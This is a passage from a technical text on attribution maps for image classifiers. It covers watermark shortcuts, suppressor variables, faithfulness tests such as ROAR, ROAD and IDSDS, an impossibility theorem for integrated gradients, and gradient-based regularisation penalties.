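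A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the attribution method. Clark and colleagues repeated the study with inverted colour encoding, in which 0 stands for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The photographs contain the same information, and the new networks behaved almost exactly like the old ones. Those trained with the class-dependent watermark again fell from 92% to 78% when the watermark stopped predicting the label.

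But for networks trained with either kind of watermark, IG now scored the watermarked area lower with the watermark than without it. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε showed the same reversal, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra attribution. Clark and colleagues infer that several of the methods respond mainly to the raw pixel values.

For IG, the baseline offers a more specific explanation. An all-zero baseline is black in the usual encoding but white in the inverted one. A pale watermark is far from black and close to white, so the factor that multiplies the gradient is smaller in the inverted encoding, just as it is small for the black dog on the lawn when the baseline is black.

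In the same study, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs in one dataset and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this data relied heavily on brightness. Yet for every attribution method except Deconvolution, the attribution on the images' lightness values mostly followed how bright the test image was, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

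#### What this means for audits

A highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut, because the maps highlighted it whether or not the network used a shortcut. A map that doesn't highlight the watermark is also poor evidence that the network ignores it, since IG gave too little weight to a watermark that the network demonstrably used when the colours were inverted. Someone can also deliberately change an attribution map without changing the predictions.

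The AUROC table was the evidence that separated the networks. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can add the watermark to images, remove it, or break its link with the class, and check whether the predictions get worse. An attribution map may still help the auditor decide what to test. The conclusion in the horse case may well be right, but the uneven distribution of the watermark supports it better than the map does.

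The same doubt applies when the relevant region stands out visually, as brain lesions often do in scans. A map might highlight a lesion because the network uses it or because the lesion is bright. Researchers who test attribution methods by inserting conspicuous artificial lesions may therefore overrate the methods.

Clark and colleagues tested one fairly small type of convolutional network and left the attribution methods at their default settings. Other networks, or a better baseline, might give smaller effects. But many people use these defaults. Anyone who claims that a map reveals a shortcut now needs to show that the map would look different if the model did not use one.

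### Suppressor variables

The strip of wall in the first section was a suppressor variable, meaning it was useful only for cancelling noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* suggests that lighting, weather, and objects that partly cover the thing to be classified can play the same role in photographs.

Suppose a shadow falls across both an object and the wall behind it. The label y is 1 for pale objects and −1 for dark ones. The input x₂ is the depth of the shadow on the wall, which is unrelated to the label. The input x₁ is the brightness of the object, which the shadow reduces, so x₁ = y − x₂. The model f = x₁ + x₂ therefore recovers the label.

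For a pale object in a shadow of depth 0.5, both inputs are 0.5 and the output is 1. IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input 0.5, so half of the attribution falls on the wall. In a shadow of depth 3, x₁ is −2 and x₂ is 3. The output is still 1, but IG now gives the object −2 and the wall 3. Anyone reading the map would think that the wall was responsible for the output and that the object counted against the right answer.

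A better path wouldn't help, because the model is linear. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so every path from the same baseline gives the same attributions, and Guided IG and Spectral IG would produce the same map as IG. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that reading a linear model's weights as importance also treats the suppressor as equal to the informative input.

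Whether the model relies on the wall depends on how we change the wall. With a shadow of depth 0.5, we can either edit the wall's pixels without changing the object or remove the shadow from the scene.

| Change | x₁ (object) | x₂ (wall) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Edit only the wall's pixels | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove the shadow from the scene | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Editing the wall halves the output, so the model relies on those pixels and the attribution on them is correct. Removing the shadow doesn't change the output, because the object brightens by exactly as much as the wall's contribution falls. In data that follows this rule, the output never varies with the shadow. *Explainable AI needs formalization* uses the same equations to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

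The model uses the wall to become less sensitive to shadows, so reading the attribution there as a sign of a shortcut would be a mistake. Forcing the model to ignore the wall would make it less accurate. Clark and colleagues give the same warning about watermarks. A network might use a watermark that partly covers an animal to infer what the animal looks like underneath, and "correcting" that network could lower its accuracy for no benefit.

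However, suppression doesn't seem to explain their main result. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained on images without watermarks, and those networks could not have learned to subtract them.

One method, Pattern, does give suppressors no attribution. Haufe and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and it scores each input of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the shadow example, the output equals the label and the shadow is unrelated to the label, so the wall scores zero. Wilming and colleagues show that this also holds in their more general case, where the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical.

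The Pattern method makes the opposite error when a model ignores an informative input. In the earlier example, two inputs both equal the label, but the model computes f = x₁. The method gives the unused x₂ the same score as x₁ because x₂ varies with the output.

Telling a suppressor from a shortcut requires knowing whether the region predicts the label on its own and whether the model relies on it. For the wall, a researcher can train a second classifier on the wall alone to see whether it predicts the label, and can edit the wall to see whether the original classifier's output changes. If the output changes but the wall alone doesn't predict the label, the classifier isn't using the wall as a shortcut, though it may be using it as a suppressor or reacting to something conspicuous.

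## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a single region, such as a watermark, can edit that region and see whether the output changes. An attribution map scores every pixel, so checking a whole map takes many edits, and the result depends on which edits are chosen. Researchers have proposed a series of tests, most of which fix a flaw in an earlier test but introduce another.

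### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test replaces pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank reference image and restores the pixels in the same order. The reference can be black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

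$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

N is the number of pixels and p is the probability of the class. The image x_del⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph with its top k pixels replaced by those of the reference, and x_ins⁽ᵏ⁾ is the reference with the photograph's top k pixels inserted. Each score is the area under the curve of p against pixels changed. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Leakage onto pixels that the network ignores should worsen both scores, because changing those pixels early leaves p the same.

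The scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, as does the top-k fraction in the BlockMNIST experiments, so they can't confirm the size of a leakage score.

The scores also depend on the scale of the logits, because halving every logit changes the probabilities. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) therefore calls such scores unsuitable for comparing maps of different networks.

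A more serious problem, which grey boxes share, is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall only because they are strange. A map could even do well by ranking first the pixels whose removal happens to lower the probability in this way.

That risk grows when someone optimises the scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They rank regions instead of single pixels during training, partly to prevent what they call pixel-level shortcut artifacts. Their maps follow object outlines closely, but because the network was trained to optimise deletion and insertion scores, good scores are weak evidence that its maps are faithful.

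### A sign-language classifier whose tighter maps were less faithful

Even so, deletion and insertion tests can contradict a visual judgement of a map. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* applied them to a small convolutional network that recognises hand signs. It compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, which weights each position in a feature map separately instead of averaging over positions. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and stayed on the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the area around it.

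The paper also reports the average drop in the model's confidence when each image is masked with its own map. The results cover 200 test images, with a blurred copy of each as the reference.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

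Grad-CAM did better on every measure. According to the paper, this is because the network gathers evidence from the whole hand, so a map confined to a few fingers leaves out evidence the network uses.

The average drop exaggerates the difference because masking an image with a compact map darkens most of the image, so the 97.40% partly reflects how small the highlighted area is. Deletion and insertion are fairer because they change the same number of pixels at each step for both methods, and Grad-CAM also scores better on them.

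If we scored these maps against an outline of the fingers, Grad-CAM++ would leak less, but it ranks lower on faithfulness. We can't tell from the numbers how much of the difference comes from the rest of the hand and how much from the background around it. Blurring only the background would show whether the attribution there is correct.

The random ranking reaches an insertion score of 0.605, because a blurred image with scattered sharp pixels soon becomes recognisable. Without that baseline, the 0.774 for Grad-CAM++ might look like a better result than it is.

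### Remove and retrain

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on, using a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The tester computes maps for all the training and test images, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a fixed colour, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered training images. If the new network's accuracy on the altered test images is low, the maps ranked the informative pixels highest.

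The new network has trained on thousands of the altered images, so they are no longer unlike its training data. In this test, several attribution methods, including the plain input gradient, ranked pixels no better than chance.

But ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one the map explains. It therefore tests whether the removed inputs were informative rather than whether the original model relied on them. In the earlier example of a redundant input, x₁ and x₂ both equal the label and the model computes f = x₁, so a perfect map puts all the attribution on x₁. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new network learns to use x₂ and its accuracy stays at 100%, so ROAR would give this perfect map the worst possible result.

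### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues saw a different weakness in ROAR. Their question was whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones, and the accuracy for one end of the ranking can't answer it. A network that does well on the top 10% of pixels might do just as well on any other 10%. DiffROAR therefore compares the two ends:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\% \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ kept})$$

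Computing it takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the second copy from the test accuracy on the first.

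A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means the high-ranked pixels predict the label better, and a negative score means they predict it worse.

In 2021, Shah and colleagues computed this for values of k from 5% to 100%, averaging five runs. For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, the score was consistently negative when k was below about 40%, meaning that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Random rankings did considerably better.

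The result did not hold for every model and dataset. Multilayer perceptrons had positive scores on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and scores near chance on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks also had positive scores on SVHN. They scored well above standard networks on all the datasets, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points for k = 10% on SVHN.

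DiffROAR has the same main limitation as ROAR, since it also measures the accuracy of new networks rather than the original one. A negative score shows that large gradients are a poor guide to which pixels are informative, but the original ResNet could still have been sensitive to the pixels with large gradients.

### ROAD: when the mask reveals the class

Retraining also creates a loophole. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a perfect map finds the object. ROAR covers the object in grey. The new network can't see the object any more, but it sees a grey patch on the left or the right and names the class correctly every time. Accuracy stays at 100%, and ROAR again rejects a perfect map. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example and analyse it with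 mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable tells us about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is the information the surviving pixels give about the class once we know the mask. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third is the information the mask still adds after we have seen the altered image, and it offsets the second.

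In the left-or-right example, the surviving pixels contain no information about the class, while the mask reveals it, which is one bit. The grey patch makes the mask visible, so the third term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If we could fill the hole undetectably, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, the correct value for a perfect map.

To measure the effect on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the masks without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of IG with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% with full images. Much of what ROAR measures can therefore come from the shape of the mask. This also strengthens the earlier suspicion that the positions of the selected pixels helped the retrained networks of Carter and colleagues. DiffROAR also leaves visible masks, which may have influenced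 its negative scores.

To make removed pixels hard to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. When neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They also add a little noise to the result so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

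They tested the remedy by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and, separately, the lowest-ranked pixels first. Both orders should rank attribution methods similarly, but when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, IG with SmoothGrad came last of four IG variants in one order and first in the other. The table gives rank correlations for eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

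| Rankings compared | Fixed fill colour | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now makes little difference, Rong and colleagues leave it out and call the resulting test remove-and-debias (ROAD). It takes 33 seconds per attribution method on their hardware, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. More importantly, ROAD runs the original network, so it tests the map against the model that the map explains.

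The correlations show that ROAD is consistent, but not that it ranks methods correctly. Filling removed pixels from their neighbours also changes the image only mildly. In a smooth patch of sky, the average of the neighbours is nearly the same as the original pixel, so ROAD can barely detect a network's reliance on the sky's colour unless a large area is missing.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

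Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the network so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. Their test divides each image into 16 patches and deletes one at a time. Beforehand, they fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one randomly chosen patch deleted, so that training and test contain the same kinds of image in the same proportions. The deleted patch is random, so its position can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. This comes close to the strict definition of faithfulness in the first section, which requires the model's training to have covered the altered inputs.

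The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_m(x_n)\big\rangle,\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here A_m is the sum of the attributions in patch m, f is the logit of the target class, and x_n⁽ᵐ⁾ is image n without patch m. The function r is the Spearman rank correlation across the patches of one image. For example, if four patches had attributions of 5, 3, 1 and −1 and logit drops of 4, 1, 2 and −0.5, the two rankings would differ only in the order of the second and third patches, and r would be 0.8.

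Fine-tuning slightly raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.1% to 76.9%. On images missing the patch whose removal was most damaging, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, which suggests that some of the original loss occurred because images with missing patches were unfamiliar to the network. A user may want an explanation of the original network rather than the fine-tuned one, but the two networks' probabilities differed by only 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16.

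The next table compares three tests on the ResNet-50. Higher scores are better in each column, but the first column uses a different scale from the other two.

| Method | Deletion in sequence | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| IG, random-noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
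| IG, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| IG, zero baseline, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| Input gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Grad-CAM scores best until the network has learned to handle missing patches, after which IG with a noise baseline scores higher. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from testing the network on unfamiliar images.

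Taking absolute values helps IG in the first column and hurts it in the other two. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters more when the altered image stays close to the original. Cancellation may also contribute, because positive and negative values within a patch offset each other only in a signed sum.

All these scores are low. The best method in the table reaches 0.255, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and most methods fell to between 0 and 0.06 with 64 smaller patches. So an ordinary attribution map of a ResNet-50 poorly predicts which parts of the image would lower the logit if deleted.

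Networks designed to be explainable had more faithful maps. BagNet-33 scored 0.797, though its accuracy was lower, at 68.4%. It classifies small patches separately and combines the results, so deleting a patch mostly removes that patch's own contribution. Among standard ResNets, the deeper ones had less faithful maps.

The test doesn't measure where attribution falls within a patch, which is 56 by 56 pixels in a standard image. It also deletes only one patch at a time, so if either of two patches is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes little and both look unimportant.

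The single-deletion score and ROAD also rank IG with SmoothGrad differently. ROAD placed it among the best of eight methods on CIFAR-10, while the single-deletion score placed it near the bottom on ImageNet. The two tests use different images, networks and ways of removing pixels, and nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting rankings. Until someone does, a claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another should name the test.

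### Randomising the weights

Other tests change the network and keep the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it can't contain much information about the trained network. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map.

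Researchers test maps from deep networks by randomising all the weights at once, one layer after another until none of the original weights remain, or a single layer while keeping the rest. A companion test compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), researchers measure the similarity between maps by rank correlation, by a structural similarity index and by comparing the directions of edges.

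*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten 0, most methods produced a clear picture of the digit even when the network had learned from shuffled labels. The numerical measures sometimes showed a difference between maps that looked almost alike.

IG was among the methods that failed, probably because one of its two factors, the pixel's change from the baseline, doesn't depend on the weights. The outline of a digit on a black background therefore stays visible in the map however the weights change.

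*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that such failures don't necessarily show that a method is unsound, because the outcome depends on the images and the task. When an image contains a single object on an empty background, attribution can only fall on that object, so maps of a trained and a random network may look alike even if the method is sound. The experiments therefore used images with more than one object and networks trained on different tasks, such as naming the digit or the shape beside it.

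Maps of these networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, although Guided Backprop had failed the original. A failure on simple images is therefore weak evidence against a method.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. If we scrambled the pixels of every gradient map in the same fixed way, the maps would be useless, but they would still pass because they would change completely with the weights.

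The Bangla sign-language paper also reports a weight-randomisation check. Randomising the last stage of the network and the classification head made the Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform, so they no longer highlighted the hand. The original highlighting therefore came from what the network had learned, not from edges in the picture. However, only the deletion and insertion results help show whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

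### An attention head that looks at annotations

Researchers can also remove a part of the trained network. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, did this for chest X-rays, which often have hospital codes or other text in a corner. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, in this case 196. Each attention head gives the patches weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the patches.

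On the first X-ray Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, head 10 in layer 8, one of the network's 144 heads, placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch with text in the top-left corner. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%. On 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the central region, which contains the lungs. When they painted over the corner text with the surrounding texture, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and didn't change in the rest.

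They then switched off the same head in a separate classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays and counted how many of the 200 diagnoses changed.

| Heads removed | All images | Images where the head favours the corner | Other images | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Three | about 10% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Removing heads changed some diagnoses, but no more often in images where the head favours the corner than in other images. In a second classifier, removing the one head changed a single diagnosis.

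Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the information about annotations is redundant, so other heads supply it when some are removed. They add that tests of a model's output can't detect this. Redundancy is possible, because transformers spread information over many heads. But the results would be the same if the classifier hardly used the annotations, and removing three heads instead of one doesn't rule that out. The one-head comparison also rests on only ten changed diagnoses, so it could miss a moderate effect.

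An attention weight measures how much one head takes from a patch, which isn't an attribution because later layers may not use what the head passes on. By layer 8, the representation at the corner patch also contains information from elsewhere in the image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first found the head in a network trained on ImageNet and never on diagnosis. The head appears to respond to strong local contrast in the corner, so it could attend there whether or not a diagnosis depends on the text.

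The researchers could have tested more directly whether the classifier relies on the corner text by comparing its diagnoses of X-rays with and without the text. This test would work however many heads carry the information. They already had copies of the X-rays without the text, but used them to measure changes in attention. Without the comparison of diagnoses, their results don't show that behavioural testing fails to find this kind of shortcut.

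### An impossibility theorem for integrated gradients

Better tests may help to choose among attribution methods, but certain methods cannot answer some questions at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every complete and linear method has this limitation. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

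The theorem concerns small changes. A user looks at the attribution of one feature and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature moved up or down by at most δ. Two assumptions are necessary:

- The feature can take any value in a range around its present one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user asks about. A black baseline satisfies this for any pixel that is bright enough.
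- The family of models is flexible enough to contain functions that behave in any way the user might be asking about near the present value, and that are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now take any two behaviours near the present value, such as "the output doesn't respond" and "the output rises steeply". The user sees only the attribution and has to say which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then, for any rule the user might follow,

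$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A small example shows why. Let the logit be s + h(n), where s is the object's contribution and n is the brightness of a watermark, on a scale that continues above 1. At n = 1, with a baseline of 0, completeness and linearity require the watermark's attribution to be h(1) − h(0). Changing h at any other brightness would leave this attribution the same.

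| h(n) | Attribution of the watermark | Slope of the logit at n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5·\|2n − 1\| − 5 | 0 | 10 |
| min(5, 10n) | 5 | 0 |
| 5n | 5 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the watermark gets no attribution, yet one model ignores it and the other responds strongly to a slight dimming. In the last two rows, it gets the same positive attribution in both models, and again only one responds. So whether or not an irrelevant region gets attribution, the map doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to small changes there.

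Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient gives the correct answer to this question if the changes are small enough, because it measures the slope at the image itself and doesn't depend on the baseline. This result agrees with the BlockMNIST results, where the gradient seems to have correctly described the response to small changes.

The theorem implies less about removing a region completely. In the table above, IG's attribution for the watermark is exactly the change in the logit when the watermark goes from 1 to 0, because the watermark and the object don't interact. When features interact, IG can also get the effect of removal wrong, as it did for the smaller of two pixel values in the first section.

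Training might never produce the least favourable models that the theorem covers, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could identify when the output was unusually sensitive to changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP came close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, which seldom matter much to a classifier. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how often IG misleads about a whole watermark in practice.

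Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating a question about a model's behaviour precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a classifier is sensitive to a watermark, for example, one can make 20 copies of an image with the watermark at different strengths and compare the classifier's outputs. This test doesn't use attributions, so theorems about their limits don't apply to it.

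This works best when the tester has a region in mind. Varying each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph separately, with 20 copies for each, would take about three million runs per image and would still miss effects that depend on several pixels at once. The result also applies only to the changes the tester tried. For example, a classifier that still works when a watermark is made fainter may fail when the watermark moves to another corner.

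## Reducing leakage by regularisation, and what it costs in accuracy

Engineers can also try to retrain a network to respond less to irrelevant regions, usually by adding a penalty on gradients or attributions to the training loss. If nobody knows which regions are irrelevant, the penalty has to cover every pixel, so it also weakens the network's response to the object and can reduce accuracy.

On BlockMNIST, the penalties proposed before 2024 barely reduced leakage, and two of them lowered accuracy by about five points. A newer penalty reduced leakage by more than a third, with a similar loss of accuracy. Adversarial training reduced leakage almost as much, with almost no loss of accuracy.

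### Penalties on the input gradient

Drucker and LeCun proposed the simplest penalty in 1992. It adds the size of the input gradient to the loss:

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\|_q^q$$

Here ℓ is the training loss for an image x with label y, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and q sets the norm. With q = 2, the penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. When this penalty is small, slight changes to the image barely affect the loss, so the network is also harder to attack.

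### Penalties on integrated gradients

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted attribution maps that an attacker can't rearrange. Some attacks change an image imperceptibly and move the attribution elsewhere without changing the prediction. On photographs of flowers, such an attack left only 8% of a standard network's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000.

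Their first objective, IG-NORM, is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

N(x, ε) is the set of images that differ from x by at most ε, and the maximum is the largest penalty for any altered image x′ in that set. The norm is the sum of the absolute values of the attributions.

These attributions explain the loss, whereas the leakage score uses attributions that explain a logit. Their path runs from the image x to a slightly altered copy x′, rather than from black to the image. *FAR* (2020) derives the objective as a limit on how much the map can change. With x as the baseline, the attributions of x are all zero, so the attributions of x′ equal the change in the map.

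Suppose we replace the norm with the plain sum of the attributions and set λ to 1. By completeness, the sum is ℓ(x′, y) − ℓ(x, y), so the objective for one image becomes

$$\ell(x, y) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x', y) - \ell(x, y)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x', y)$$

This is the loss used in adversarial training, which trains the network on the altered copy of each image that gives the highest loss. It is therefore already a kind of attribution penalty, but a weak one, because attributions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

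The second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the norm to the adversarial loss with a weight β:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\{\ell(x', y) + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1\big\}\Big]$$

In a single-layer network, cancellation isn't a problem if the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, because the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that every change raises the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case IG-NORM with λ = 1 is the same as adversarial training.

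The input-gradient penalty is a special case too. If we approximate the IG integral with a single gradient at x, each pixel's attribution is its change times the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel. The norm is largest when every pixel changes by ε, where it equals ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the gradient penalty with q = 1.

Chen and colleagues tested both objectives on four datasets. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

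| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.17% | 98.40% | 98.74% | 98.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.86% | 85.73% | 85.13% | 85.44% |
| GTSRB | 98.57% | 97.59% | 97.02% | 95.68% |
| Flower | 86.76% | 83.82% | 85.29% | 82.35% |

The paper describes the drop in accuracy as very small, which is fair for MNIST but not for Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy falls by more than five points. Most of that drop also occurred with adversarial training alone.

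In return, the maps became more stable. On MNIST, 71% of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100 after an attack on a network trained with IG-NORM, compared with 47% for standard training and 63% for adversarial training. But a stable map isn't necessarily correct, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A map that always highlighted the null block would score perfectly on this measure. They thought their method could plausibly help remove spurious correlations, but left that question to future research.

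They also had trouble minimising the penalty. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, while the norm of the attributions was still between 10 and 20. They suspect that the second derivatives needed to train on gradients are unstable in deep networks.

### The marginal-density penalty

Yang and colleagues argue that the input-gradient penalty misses leakage because it considers only one class at a time. To derive an alternative, they treat the classifier as a model of how probable each image is. They define the joint density of an image x and a class i as e^{fᵢ(x)}/Z, where fᵢ is the logit of class i and Z is a constant. Summing over the classes gives the marginal density, which doesn't depend on a label:

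$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

Nobody can compute Z, because it is an integral over all possible images. But Z doesn't depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}\,\nabla_x f_i(x)}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\,\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

Here p(i | x) is the softmax probability of class i. The density gradient is thus an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities of their classes. The new training loss adds its norm:

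$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda\,\Big\|\sum_i p(i \mid x)\,\nabla_x f_i(x)\Big\|_2$$

Despite its name, this density need not resemble the real distribution of images. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes the density but not the class probabilities, so the ordinary loss stays the same.

#### Do class-specific penalties miss leakage?

By the same definitions, the gradient of a single logit fᵢ is the gradient of the log density of images of class i. Yang and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the logit of the labelled class makes the network smooth only under that label. The network could still respond to irrelevant features through the other logits.

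We can check this with two classes, A and B, and one null pixel n in an image of class A. The table compares the gradient of A's logit, the gradient of the loss and the density gradient, all with respect to n. For the usual loss, the loss gradient equals the density gradient minus the gradient of the labelled class's logit.

| Slope of logits A and B in n | Probability of A | Logit gradient | Loss gradient | Density gradient |
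|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 99% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 99% | 3 | −0.03 | 2.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 99% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 and 3 | 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last row is the case Yang and colleagues have in mind. The null pixel affects only B's logit, so the density penalty detects it but a penalty on A's logit doesn't. The density penalty has this advantage only when the network is unsure. At 99% confidence, the density gradient and the logit gradient differ by at most 0.03, so the two penalties are nearly the same on images the network classifies confidently. A penalty on the labelled class's logit would also usually detect B's dependence on n in training images of class B.

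The table suggests that some penalties might also miss leakage because they use the loss. When the network is confident, the loss gradient is close to zero even if n strongly affects the logits. IG-NORM penalises attributions of the loss, so training could make the penalty small without much changing a leakage score computed from a logit. The same could apply to Drucker and LeCun's version of the input-gradient penalty, which also uses the loss, whereas Yang and colleagues define that penalty with the logit.

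In the first row, n raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the prediction, but the density penalty would still discourage it. Some of the resulting fall in the leakage score could therefore come from removing contributions that never influenced a decision.

### Results on BlockMNIST

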